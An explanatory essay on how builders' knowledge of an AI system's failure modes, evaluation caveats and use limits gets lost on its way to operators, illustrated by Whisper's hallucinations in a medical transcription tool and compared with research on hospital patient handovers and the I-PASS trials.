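# What is lost when an AI system passes from its builders to its operators

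## What is handed over with an AI system, and where it can be lost

Most organisations that use an AI system did not make it. One company trains a model, another may build a product on top of it, and a hospital or a bank then uses the product. The software is passed on intact, but what its makers learned while training and testing it may not be, including how it goes wrong, how far its test results can be trusted, and which jobs it is unfit for. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, gives the example of an employer who uses an AI system to help with hiring and needs to know whether the people in its training data resemble the applicants.

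A handover is the transfer of a system, with responsibility and information, from one party to another. The builder ("provider" in European law) is the organisation that trains or develops the AI system. The operator ("deployer") puts it to use and answers for that use. An integrator, a company that builds a product on another company's model, often comes between them. One organisation can fill two of these roles. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a bank that builds a tool for screening job applicants on an outside company's language model. A human resources department then runs the tool.

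### A hospital buys a note-taking tool

OpenAI trained Whisper, a model that turns recorded speech into text, and released it for anyone to download. Another company, Nabla, retrained it on medical language and built it into a tool that drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. The Associated Press reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). OpenAI is the builder here, Nabla is the integrator, and the health systems are the operators.

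Whisper sometimes transcribes things nobody said. In one recording a speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript described him killing a number of people. Another transcript included a nonexistent drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Researchers who checked more than 13,000 short, clear clips found 187 cases of invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of about 1% of transcriptions, with roughly 38% of those potentially harmful or misleading. It also cites a much higher rate for recordings without speech, with one version of the model producing text for 40.3% of them. All these figures are for Whisper as OpenAI released it, before any retraining by Nabla.

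Tools that draft medical notes remain widely used and still make mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 in use in Britain's National Health Service, none of which was a regulated medical device.

### Three kinds of knowledge

OpenAI knew that Whisper could invent text and said so in the document it published with the model. That document contains examples of all three kinds of knowledge that a builder can hand on.

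A *known failure mode* is a kind of input or situation in which the builder has seen the system go wrong. For example, according to the page for OpenAI's *whisper-tiny*, the smallest version of the model, the output may include text that nobody spoke in the recording.

An *evaluation caveat* is a condition on a test result, such as the population, settings or version it holds for. For example, the small model's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) is 7.5% on one set of clean recordings, 17% on a harder set from the same collection, and 141% on a set from elsewhere. The 7.5% figure therefore means little without the name of the test set.

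An *intended-use limit* is a statement of what the system is for, what it is unfit for, or how an operator must set it up. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where transcription errors can do serious harm.

A hospital would use each of these differently. If it knows the failure mode, it can tell doctors to look for sentences they do not remember. The caveat gives the hospital a reason to test the tool on its own patients' speech, which OpenAI also strongly recommends. The use limit is relevant to whether the hospital should buy the tool at all.

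Builders also keep learning after a release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and expanded its evaluation caveats six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A copy saved on the first day lacks these additions.

### The documents that carry it

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and its limitations. The paper, presented at a conference in 2019, cited the electronics industry's datasheets as one precedent and included two example cards.

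One sample document describes a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem to its readers. It contains all three kinds of knowledge on a single page. The failure mode is that the first version of the classifier did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The caveat is that the test comments were synthetic and covered only a small, specific set. The use limit is "Not intended for fully automated moderation."

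The model card format suits a model built for one task. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Large laboratories now also publish a system card, a much longer safety and evaluation report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations with different safeguards, so an operator must know which configuration it is buying to tell which results apply.

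Use limits also appear in two documents with more legal force. An acceptable use policy lists the uses the builder permits and forbids, and a licence sets the terms on which others may copy and use the model. Where a limit appears can matter more than how it is worded. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that the company's usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through OpenAI's own interface, while the model card for the downloadable version only recommends against them. The downloadable version's licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict what anyone uses it for.

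The last document is the instructions for use, which go to the operator with the finished product. If there is an integrator, it writes the instructions and can pass on only what it has received or found out itself. Punzi and colleagues point out that European law entitles integrators to only part of the technical documentation that builders must prepare for the authorities.

### Four stages of loss

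Knowledge about an AI system can be lost at any of four stages: nobody writes it down, someone writes it down but nobody passes it on, the operator receives it but does not read or understand it, or the operator understands it but does not act on it.

Some information is lost because developers never write it down. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. In those studies, developers left questions blank or pasted in text about other systems because they were short of time. They also forgot details they had not recorded during development. Some avoided writing about ethical risks because they felt unqualified to speculate about every possible use. Winecoff and Bogen also suggest, as a plausible guess rather than a finding, that fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may play a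 part. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that documentation is still incomplete in fields including limitations, intended use and safety risks.

**Written but not passed on.** Microsoft offers the large version of Whisper in its cloud catalogue. In OpenAI's *Whisper*, the warnings about this version match those for the small one. Microsoft's catalogue page, *openai-whisper-large*, instead has a one-paragraph summary that ChatGPT generated. The summary omits the warning that Whisper can invent text. It replaces the recommendation against high-risk uses with advice to use the model "with caution in high-risk domains". It also reverses a statement about surveillance. OpenAI did not expect the cost of transcription to be what holds surveillance back, but the summary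 says this cost "may limit the expansion of surveillance projects".

Microsoft discloses that ChatGPT wrote the summary and tells readers to review the original card, so a careful customer can recover what is missing. This is only one page, so we can't infer from it how often such losses happen. Warnings can also survive a retelling. Staff at Hugging Face wrote part of the Whisper card on their own site and copied other parts from the original, and the warnings remained. Still, the softer wording has appeared elsewhere. IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024) attributes the "with caution" phrase to OpenAI's own guidelines. The phrase may have come from the catalogue or from another source.

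**Information can be passed on but not read or understood.** Sometimes it is hard to find. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish models and people who reuse them, 54% of one group and 42% of the other agreed that the information exists but is scattered across code repositories, model pages and papers. Sometimes there is too much of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and the reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, who routinely reads such cards, admits to skipping parts. Builders have begun to respond. OpenAI published a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), on the same day as the GPT-6 Astra card.

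A short text can also fail if it is vague. OpenAI's warning about Whisper refers to "decision-making contexts" but does not mention medical notes. Burke and Schellmann treat the hospitals' use of Whisper as going against the warning, which seems the natural reading, since doctors make decisions from notes. But a hospital manager could read the same sentence carefully and conclude that typing up a conversation is not a decision.

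**Understood but not acted on.** People who have good information may still lack a plan. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted but, like those without it, struggled to say what they would do about them. The 40 health systems may also belong here, but we do not know whether anyone in them had read OpenAI's card. If no one had, the loss came earlier and would need a different remedy.

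Nabla certainly understood Whisper's limitations. Nabla (2024) says they are why it spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. It also checks each statement in a draft note against the transcript and reminds doctors to review the result. But doctors must rely on memory for that review, because the tool does not keep the audio by default. A former OpenAI engineer told Burke and Schellmann that this takes away the means of catching errors. Nabla answers that storing every consultation would create worse privacy problems, and that clinicians can opt in to storage for each visit. Nabla acted on the limitations it knew about, but it still went ahead in a field that OpenAI's use limit arguably covers.

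Nabla's case also suggests that an item can survive the handover but no longer be accurate. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau report that they ran the 187 problem clips through Nabla's model and did not see the same faults. The company was testing its own product, and the test was lenient because the clips had been chosen for Whisper's failures, and a retrained model could fail on others. But if the result holds, OpenAI's warning, copied word for word into Nabla's instructions, would be partly wrong about Nabla's product. After retraining, someone has to test an old warning again before passing it on.

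### The arithmetic

The losses multiply. The numbers below are invented, to show how.

| Stage | Share that survives (invented) | Items left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the item down | 0.8 | 80 |
| Someone passes it on to the operator | 0.5 | 40 |
| The operator reads and understands it | 0.5 | 20 |
| The operator acts on it | 0.7 | 14 |

The overall survival rate, the share of initial items that remain at the end, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. No stage in this example loses more than half of the items that reach it, but 86 of every 100 initial items never affect what the operator does.

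Each share is a fraction of what survived the previous stage. The 0.7 means that operators act on 70% of the items they have understood, not 70% of everything the builder knew. Most real studies look at one stage, and the survival rate at that stage is a ceiling on the overall rate because no share can exceed 1. If only half the written items reach the operator, at most half of what the builder knew can survive, however well the other stages go.

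By the same calculation, the total would rise from 0.14 to 0.175 if builders wrote down everything, and would double to 0.28 if they and the integrators passed on everything already written. An integrator in the middle lowers the total, because the item must reach the integrator and be understood there, then go through both steps again on its way to the operator. With the same invented shares, the total becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.035.

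The sum counts every item equally, although one lost warning about invented drugs may matter more than ten lost footnotes. It also leaves out what operators discover by testing or going back to the builder's original card.

### Why compare with hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem many times a day. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* uses the standard definition of a clinical handover, a "transfer of professional responsibility and accountability" for a patient's care to another person or group. Nurses may do this three or more times a day, according to *The influence of nursing handover on nurses' mental health*, and *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* cites an estimate of more than 4,000 handovers a day in a typical university hospital. Researchers have measured hospital handovers by listing what the outgoing nurse or doctor knows,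 observing the exchange and counting how much of it reaches the next person.

A patient handover resembles an AI handover in that someone who knows a case well passes it to someone who will be responsible for it, and the receiver cannot easily see what is missing. But a patient handover usually has a named receiver, takes minutes, and concerns one patient whom both people can see. The receiver can also ask questions on the spot. An AI handover is often a document for readers the builder will never meet. Users downloaded one version of Whisper, for example, more than 4.2 million times in a single month of 2024. Winecoff and Bogen note that when the operator and the builder are separate organisations, operators usually find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to question the people who developed the model. NTIA observes that builders, in turn, may know little about where their systems are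 used, and so fail to mention limitations that matter there.

Some patient handovers are closer to the AI case. In some settings, nurses take over by reading only the patient's record, a style that *Developing an Evidence-Based Nursing Handover Standard for a Multi-Site Public Hospital* lists alongside bedside and spoken handovers. *Handover of Critical Patients in Urgent Care and Emergency Settings* distinguishes temporary transfers, such as a shift change, from definitive ones, such as a move to another hospital, and notes that in an emergency the handover may be the only chance to exchange information. A company that downloads a model and never hears from its builder is in much the same position.

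AI handovers could lose more information than hospital ones because they lack a conversation, but they could also lose less, because a model card doesn't depend on a tired person's memory at the end of a shift and an operator can reread it. A loss rate from a hospital ward is therefore a reason to look for similar losses in AI, but a poor estimate of their size.

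## How much information hospital handovers lose

The best-controlled measurement comes from an experiment in Bristol, England. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, Bhabra and colleagues (2007) invented 12 patients with 20 facts each, and five doctors passed the facts along a chain. For four patients, the doctors only talked. For another four, the receiving doctor also took notes, and for the last four, a typed sheet of the facts accompanied the conversation. Each method therefore started with 80 facts. Because the researchers had written them all, they knew exactly what information could be lost.

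When the doctors only talked, 33% of the facts survived one handover and 2.5% (two of 80) survived five. With notes, 92% survived one handover and 85.5% survived five. With the typed sheet, 99% remained at the end. The doctors lost important facts about as often as minor ones, so the few that survived did not make a sensible summary of the patient.

### Retention per handover

Results from chains of different lengths are easier to compare as an average per handover. If every handover keeps the same share *r*, then *r*⁵ is left after five, and *r* is the fifth root of the final share:

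- speech alone: 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48
- speech with notes: 0.855^(1/5) ≈ 0.97

On average, talking kept about 48% of the facts per handover, and notes kept about 97%. The difference compounds with each handover, so it is much larger after five than after one.

The first handover lost a larger share of the facts than the later ones. At the average rate of 48% kept per handover, 38 of the 80 spoken facts would have survived the first step, but only about 26 (33%) did. The remaining four handovers kept about 52% each. Notes show a smaller difference, with 92% kept at the first handover and about 98% at each later one. This is probably because the first receiver had to remember all the facts, including the forgettable ones, while later doctors received fewer facts, which had already proved easy to remember. The average therefore overstates how much a short chain keeps, and 33% is the better figure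 for comparing Bristol with a single handover.

The experiment was small and artificial. It had only five volunteers, so one doctor with a bad memory could have changed the result for everyone further down the chain. They worked in a quiet room, which probably helped them. But they also had to memorise dozens of facts about strangers without a pen or a patient's record, which few doctors ever have to do, and this probably made spoken handovers look worse than they are on a ward.

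The figure for notes also varies between simulations. *Handoffs*, a chapter by Friesen, White and Byers in a US handbook for nurses, describes an earlier simulation in which Pothier and colleagues put 12 fictional patients through five handovers. A printed sheet again preserved nearly all the information (96 to 100%) and speech alone preserved little (0 to 26%), but notes preserved only 31 to 58%. If 31% is what remained after the fifth handover, notes preserved about 79% per handover, not 97%. Speech alone also introduced false facts about the patients, which notes and the sheet did not, and a survival rate does not count such errors. An example from AI is the summary in Microsoft's catalogue that reversed OpenAI's statement about surveillance.

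The typed sheet did so well because nobody had to remember or retype anything, but any mistakes on it would also have lasted through all five handovers. Friesen and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 67% of the sheets doctors used for handovers, including missing allergies and wrong information about medication. Even a correct sheet goes out of date. Vineet Arora, a doctor at the University of Chicago who studies handovers, warns in *Problems with handoffs?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2011) that electronic records make it too easy to paste in old text, although doctors may change high-risk drugs every day. Someone has to keep the sheet current, just as someone has to replace a saved copy of a system card when the builder revises the card.

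### What senders leave out

The Bristol doctors were trying to pass on everything. On a real ward the sender chooses what to mention.

Devlin, Kozij and colleagues (2014), in *Morning Handover of On-Call Issues*, watched 26 days of morning handovers at two teaching hospitals in Toronto, where the trainee who had covered the night reported to the day team. They searched the patients' records (453, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Handback*, 2014) for what had happened overnight and found 141 clinically important issues. The trainees left 40.4% of these out of the handover (95% confidence interval 32.3% to 48.5%). The omissions included cases of chest discomfort in which heart tests had been ordered, and cases in which consultants had advised holding off on blood thinners.

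The patient's written record covered fewer than one in ten of the issues that trainees left out of the conversation with the day team. Trainees wrote nothing in the record about 85.8% of all the issues, and 37% appeared in neither the conversation nor the record. Both hospitals had an online tool for handover notes, and trainees used it for 7.8% of the issues. In *Hospital Nightcall*, an interview, two of the researchers said they had suspected there would be omissions but the missing notes surprised them.

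In terms of the four stages, these issues were lost before anyone could misunderstand them. Of the counting methods in the hospital studies, this one is closest to what one would want for AI, because it starts from what happened rather than from what the sender chose to write down. It could still miss an issue that left no trace in the record, so the true omission rate may be higher.

Sunnybrook Research Institute's *Always Connect* describes three ways of running the handover meeting. In 63% of handovers the team went through a written list patient by patient, in 22% the trainee got one chance to raise whatever seemed worth raising, and in 15% the trainee told a senior colleague. Devlin and colleagues found that the odds of an issue coming up were about four times as high when the team went through a list. Nobody assigned the teams to a method, so the teams with lists may just have been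 more careful. But a patient's name would plausibly jog the trainee's memory, and a team with a list also knows where to resume after an interruption. The headings of a model card might jog a developer's memory too, although Winecoff and Bogen's review suggests that developers often leave those sections blank.

Losses look even larger when researchers count everything the sender could have mentioned. Dusse, Pütz and colleagues observed 97 transfers from surgery to intensive care at a German teaching hospital (*Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover*, 2021). An observer with a 55-item checklist noted what the anaesthetist said and compared it with the written records. The average handover took 2 minutes 26 seconds. Handovers shorter than two minutes covered 24% of the documented information, those of two to three minutes covered 40%, and longer ones covered 48%.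 Weighted by the number of handovers in each group, this comes to about 37%.

The anaesthetists mentioned complications during surgery in 93.8% of cases and the operation itself in 82%, but allergies in 42% and long-term medication in only 6%. They reported liver disease every time it was in the records but never reported chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition that can make it hard to take a patient off a ventilator. Dusse and colleagues suggest that the anaesthetists left out common conditions because intensive care staff consider them anyway, and drug lists because the staff could read them in the file.

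If so, part of the missing 63% is a reasonable division of labour and not a loss. But the sender has to guess what the receiver already knows, and may guess wrong. An AI developer may likewise see no need to mention a weakness that every other developer knows about but a hospital manager does not.

The study used one observer and an unvalidated checklist, and it did not test whether the intensive care staff understood what they heard. The effect of interruptions is also unclear. A third of the handovers were interrupted at least once, with no measurable effect on completeness, but in Toronto distractions were associated with more omissions.

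Having experts choose the essential items in advance avoids counting trivial ones. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, did this in a simulation at Geneva's university hospitals. Three senior doctors agreed on what a good handover of each simulated case had to contain. Thirty doctors then each took over four patients, dealt with a nurse's calls about those and two new ones, and handed all six on to a colleague. On average they passed on 51.9% of the essential items, with a range of 16% to 68%. The more senior half of the group, who averaged 6.5 more years of experience, did no better than the rest.

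Only 37% of what the Geneva doctors said was on the experts' list, so they were not just being brief. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have drawn up a different list, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences of opinion. But a receiver who hears that much extra detail also has to work out which parts matter.

### Why senders think they got through

The person taking over may not register everything mentioned in a handover. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues conducted 52 interviews, covering 72 patients, with interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) at a children's hospital in Chicago. After a handover, the outgoing intern predicted which pieces of information about each patient the incoming intern would name as the most important, and why they mattered. The incoming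 intern then named them.

The outgoing intern failed to convey the most important piece of information 60% of the time, despite believing they had conveyed it. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Yet they rated each other's handovers highly.

These were good conditions for a handover. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns had 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising. They also had the written handover notes with them during the interviews. Having information on paper kept facts from being lost in Bristol, but the two interns in Chicago still came away with different ideas of what mattered.

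Some unknown part of the 60% is disagreement about priorities rather than lost information. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), a later paper on the psychology of miscommunication, explains that the researchers asked for the three most important items per patient. An intern who understood an item but ranked it fourth would therefore count as a failure. That is still a problem if the outgoing intern was right about what was urgent, but it is different from forgetting. The researchers also completed only 59% of the possible interviews.

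Chang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentric thinking. Senders know what they mean, so they find it hard to imagine how the message sounds to someone who doesn't. Keysar and Henly tested the idea in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) by asking people to say ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", so that a listener would understand the intended meaning. A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle hears a clear pause after "woman", but the listener does not. Speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them.

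Inside knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In the same experiments, people who overheard the speaker and knew the intended meaning did not consistently overestimate how well the speaker was understood. Perhaps trying to get a message across adds to the speaker's confidence.

Receivers are overconfident too, although, unlike senders, they aren't misled by already knowing what was meant. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One person in each pair said 12 ambiguous phrases, and the other chose between four possible meanings for each. The listeners were right 44% of the time, but the speakers estimated 70% and the listeners estimated 85%. In 61% of cases both believed they had succeeded, and in about half of those cases both were wrong.

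That last result counts against any remedy that relies on the receiver to ask questions, because people ask when they notice that they have not understood. Arora told Today's Hospitalist that receivers tend to fill the gaps with a story of their own. Having the receiver repeat the message back does not depend on the receiver feeling unsure. This step is part of I-PASS, a structured handover method that hospitals have since tested in trials.

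The experiment with the Mandarin speakers may be closer to a model card than a hospital handover is. The listeners could not ask questions, and the paper applies its results directly to other one-way communication, such as emails and letters, but only tentatively to conversation. One important difference is that the listeners had to go by tone of voice, while the writer of a model card can revise an ambiguous sentence until it is clear, if they notice the ambiguity.

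*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a Chinese dialect, because the closer language made them more confident. A buyer who knows some of the vocabulary of machine learning might similarly overestimate how well they understand a model card, though the study did not involve reading technical documents.

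### Tasks, advice and facts

In Chicago, some kinds of information got across much better than others.

| Kind of item | Example (invented) | Share that got across |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on what to expect | "If the fever comes back, take a blood culture." | 69% |
| Task | "Check the blood count at midnight." | 65% |
| Fact | "This patient had pneumonia last winter." | 38% |

Chang and colleagues compared different pieces of information, not the same piece in different forms, so their study does not show that senders should turn facts into tasks. Receivers may remember tasks better because they have to carry them out. Tasks may also have done well because of how the study counted success, since two interns can more easily agree that a job due at midnight is important than agree on which part of a patient's history is. In that case, a fact rewritten as a task might do no better than the original.

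Still, people who receive handovers seem to want more advice. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who look after patients just out of surgery told interviewers that advice on what to expect was extremely useful, and complained of handovers that recited data without context. Arora says in *Today's Hospitalist* that an instruction to "check CBC" (a complete blood count) leaves the receiver wondering whether to watch the white cells or the platelets, so the sender should give the reason for the test and explain what to do with the result.

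Doctors give little advice of this kind unless trained to. In Geneva it made up 7% of what they passed on, while the patient summary made up 73%, and 54% of handovers contained no advice. But the experts' ideal handover was similar, with 9% advice and 72% summary. Most of a good handover consists of facts, which the receiver needs to make sense of the advice.

Model cards also consist largely of facts. The Chicago result suggests the hypothesis that operators will more often take in and use information about a known failure mode when the card tells them what to do about it than when the card states it as a fact. For Whisper, the advice might read, "If the recording has a long silence, check that part of the transcript for sentences nobody said."

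This is only a hypothesis. It rests on one study of interns talking about sick children, and a reader of a model card can reread a fact. Advice is also harder to write, because the builder has to know how the operator will use the system and often does not. It also applies to fewer operators. An instruction to doctors about draft notes doesn't help a court that transcribes hearings, while the fact that Whisper can invent text applies to both. A fair test would be to describe the same failure mode to two groups of operators, as a fact to one and as advice to the other, and count how many people in each group then catch the error.

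## Trials of structured handover in hospitals

A structured handover follows a fixed list of items, usually with training and a written sheet. In tests, handovers nearly always become more complete. Harm to patients fell in two large studies that compared hospitals with their own past, but researchers found no such fall in the main randomised trials.

### I-PASS and the programme around it

The best-known method is I-PASS, named after the initials of its five items. According to Harvard Medical School, the paediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan created it because trainee doctors learned a set format for presenting patients on ward rounds but had nothing similar for shift changes.

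| Item | What it covers | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | "She is the one to watch tonight." |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened, the current plan | "She's four, came in yesterday with pneumonia, and is on antibiotics and oxygen." |
| Action list | Jobs for the next shift | "Check her oxygen level at ten." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do then | "If she needs more oxygen, order a chest X-ray and call the senior doctor." |
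| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and the sender corrects them | "So she's the sickest. I check her at ten and call if she needs more oxygen." |

The last item is a read-back, which can expose a misunderstanding that neither person has noticed. The contingency item covers the kind of advice missing from more than half of the Geneva handovers.

A sender can also complete an item by saying that there is nothing to report. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer (2014) counted "nothing to do" as a complete action list, and an explicit statement that no problems were likely as a complete contingency plan. The receiver then knows that the sender considered the question. Someone who finds a blank section in a model card can't tell whether the writer considered it.

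The list is one of seven parts of a training programme. Trainees attend a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handover technique, practise in a one-hour role-playing session and work through a computer module on their own. Senior doctors take a course on teaching the method, then observe real handovers using a standard form and give feedback. The seventh part is a campaign, with a logo and posters, to keep the practice going. The hospitals in the 2014 study also built the five items into their written handover sheets.

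### The nine-hospital study

Starmer tested the programme on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. At each hospital, researchers counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and counted again in the same six months a year later. A research nurse searched patients' records, incident reports and daily reports from trainees. Two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from decided whether it was an error and whether it had caused harm.

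The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that caused no harm | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Both spoken and written handovers included every item on the researchers' checklist more often. They took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

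A before-and-after study cannot prove that the programme caused these reductions, because other changes over the same months could have contributed. A hospital might have hired more nurses or installed better prescribing software, for example. Doctors may also take more care when they know someone is counting their errors. The hospitals started in three waves, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the result, but hospitals may have been getting safer in general.

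The rate of non-preventable harm eases some of these doubts. This harm comes from treatment that involved no error, such as an unforeseeable reaction to a drug, so better handovers should not affect it. If the nurses had searched less thoroughly in the second period, or if the patients had been less sick, this rate should have fallen too, but it barely changed.

Comparing preventable with non-preventable events cannot separate the effect of I-PASS from that of other safety measures, since better prescribing software would also reduce only preventable events. The comparison is also imprecise. The rates imply about 165 non-preventable events before the programme and 146 after it, and by a rough calculation, chance could hide a real fall of about a quarter. The two doctors initially agreed only 72% of the time on whether harm was preventable.

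Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, while two recorded slightly more errors than before. Yet handovers improved at all nine, and Starmer could not explain why errors did not fall everywhere. At the hospital with the largest reduction, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would have been about 17% instead of 23%.

Some kinds of error changed much more than others. Medication errors made up about half the total and hardly changed (12.0 per 100 admissions before, 11.1 after). Errors in taking patients' histories or examining them fell from 43 to none. A fall to exactly zero could partly reflect a change in how people classified errors.

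Starmer's case for a causal effect is still reasonable. Handovers improved when errors fell, the improvement recurred at several hospitals, and the harm that handovers should not affect stayed about the same. The programme plausibly prevented some harm, but the headline figures make the size of the effect look much more certain than it is.

AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a short summary of this study from a US government health agency, calls I-PASS the gold standard but mixes up two of the study's results. It says preventable harm fell by 23%, but that was the fall in all errors, and preventable harm fell by 30%. The correct figure would have made the programme look better, so the mistake seems to be an ordinary slip.

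### A follow-up in 32 hospitals

The next study tested whether the programme would work for adult patients, in community hospitals and with less money. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 hospitals that introduced I-PASS between 2015 and 2017. Doctors who had used I-PASS before coached each hospital, visited it once and reviewed its results every month.

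After the programme, doctors usually or always covered all five items aloud in 66% of observed sessions, up from 20% before it. The equivalent share for written handovers rose from 10% to 74%. Observers rated the receiver's read-back as very good or excellent in 83% of cases, up from 31%.

Reported harm from bad handovers fell by 47%. Serious harm went from 1.7 to 0.9 events per trainee per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

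These figures are weaker evidence than those from 2014 because they come from a survey of trainees. The 58.6% who responded had to recall how many patients had come to harm during their latest period on the ward, typically two to four weeks, and judge whether a handover was to blame. A doctor who has just learned a new handover method, in a hospital where posters promote it, may be less inclined to blame the handover when something goes wrong.

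The figure for serious harm is also based on few events. The researchers collected 245 surveys before the programme began. If each covered two to four weeks of work, together they covered roughly 9 to 19 years, which at 1.7 events a year is only about 16 to 32 serious events.

Starmer and colleagues point out that the reduction is similar in size to those in their earlier studies, which used more thorough methods. This is somewhat reassuring, but the follow-up had no comparison group either, and the researchers chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, so these were hospitals that wanted to improve. The faculty members who rated the handovers also knew which period each one came from.

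Several of the researchers, including Starmer and Landrigan, hold shares in the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, a company that helps hospitals adopt the method. Harvard Medical School reports that the company works with about 50 hospitals. The researchers designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians who were not involved in the company analysed the data.

### Randomised trials

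*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial at Vancouver General Hospital. One senior trainee there covers more than 100 patients at night, so the day teams hand over only some of them. The researchers randomly assigned nine teams to a new handover method and nine to their usual practice. Randomising whole teams reduced the chance that trained doctors would pass the method on to colleagues in the comparison group.

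The 45-minute training taught doctors which patients to hand over, such as new arrivals and anyone with abnormal vital signs in the past day, and gave them a list of what to say about each one. It also set a time and a quiet place for the conversation. The list was SIGNOUT? rather than I-PASS. It includes likely problems with a plan for each and ends with a chance to ask questions, but it has no read-back.

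The trained teams handed over 62.9 patients per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 46.9 for the other teams. The night doctors also tested or treated more of the trained teams' patients (26.4 per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 17.6). Tam and colleagues suggest this was because the day teams had left specific instructions, for example to give blood if a test result fell below a certain level.

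The trial found no reduction in errors. Reviewers found errors in the care of 12 of the 250 patients (4.8%) whom the trained teams had handed over, and 8 of 196 (4.1%) in the comparison group. With so few events, the result is compatible with anything from half to nearly three times the risk of error. Starmer's 23% reduction lies well within that range. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 23% reduction from a rate of 4.1%, and more to allow for the grouping of patients into teams.

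The comparison is also weak because the reviewers looked for errors only among patients whom a team had handed over, and the training changed which patients those were. If an untrained team forgot to mention a patient and the night doctor then made a mistake, that mistake would not count. The trial could therefore have missed the expected benefit of handing over more patients. The count of deaths in hospital covered all patients and was also similar, with 46 in the trained teams and 52 in the others, but many deaths have nothing to do with handovers.

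Tam and colleagues offer other reasons why a real improvement in handovers might not reduce harm. The untrained teams probably already handed over the sickest patients. The night doctors were experienced and could read a patient's chart when a nurse called. The hospital also had automatic alerts for abnormal test results. The trained teams also only partly adopted the training, with only 49% of their handovers happening face to face, compared with 38.5% in the other group.

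Two trials in intensive care used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts with its usual practice and switches to the new method on a randomly assigned date. Researchers can compare units that have switched with units that have not, which makes the design stronger than a plain before-and-after study. But the new method is used later, on average, than the old one, so the analysis has to separate its effect from any general trend over time.

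One of these trials tested a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units at two hospital systems in 2015 and 2016. It covered 1,488 handovers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry*. Clinicians felt poorly prepared for their shift because of a bad handover in 10.2% of cases under the old method and 7.2% under the new one. The estimate from the trial's statistical model was much larger, an 81% reduction in the odds. Its range was wide, from 26% to 97%, so the trial is better evidence that the new method helped than of how much it helped.

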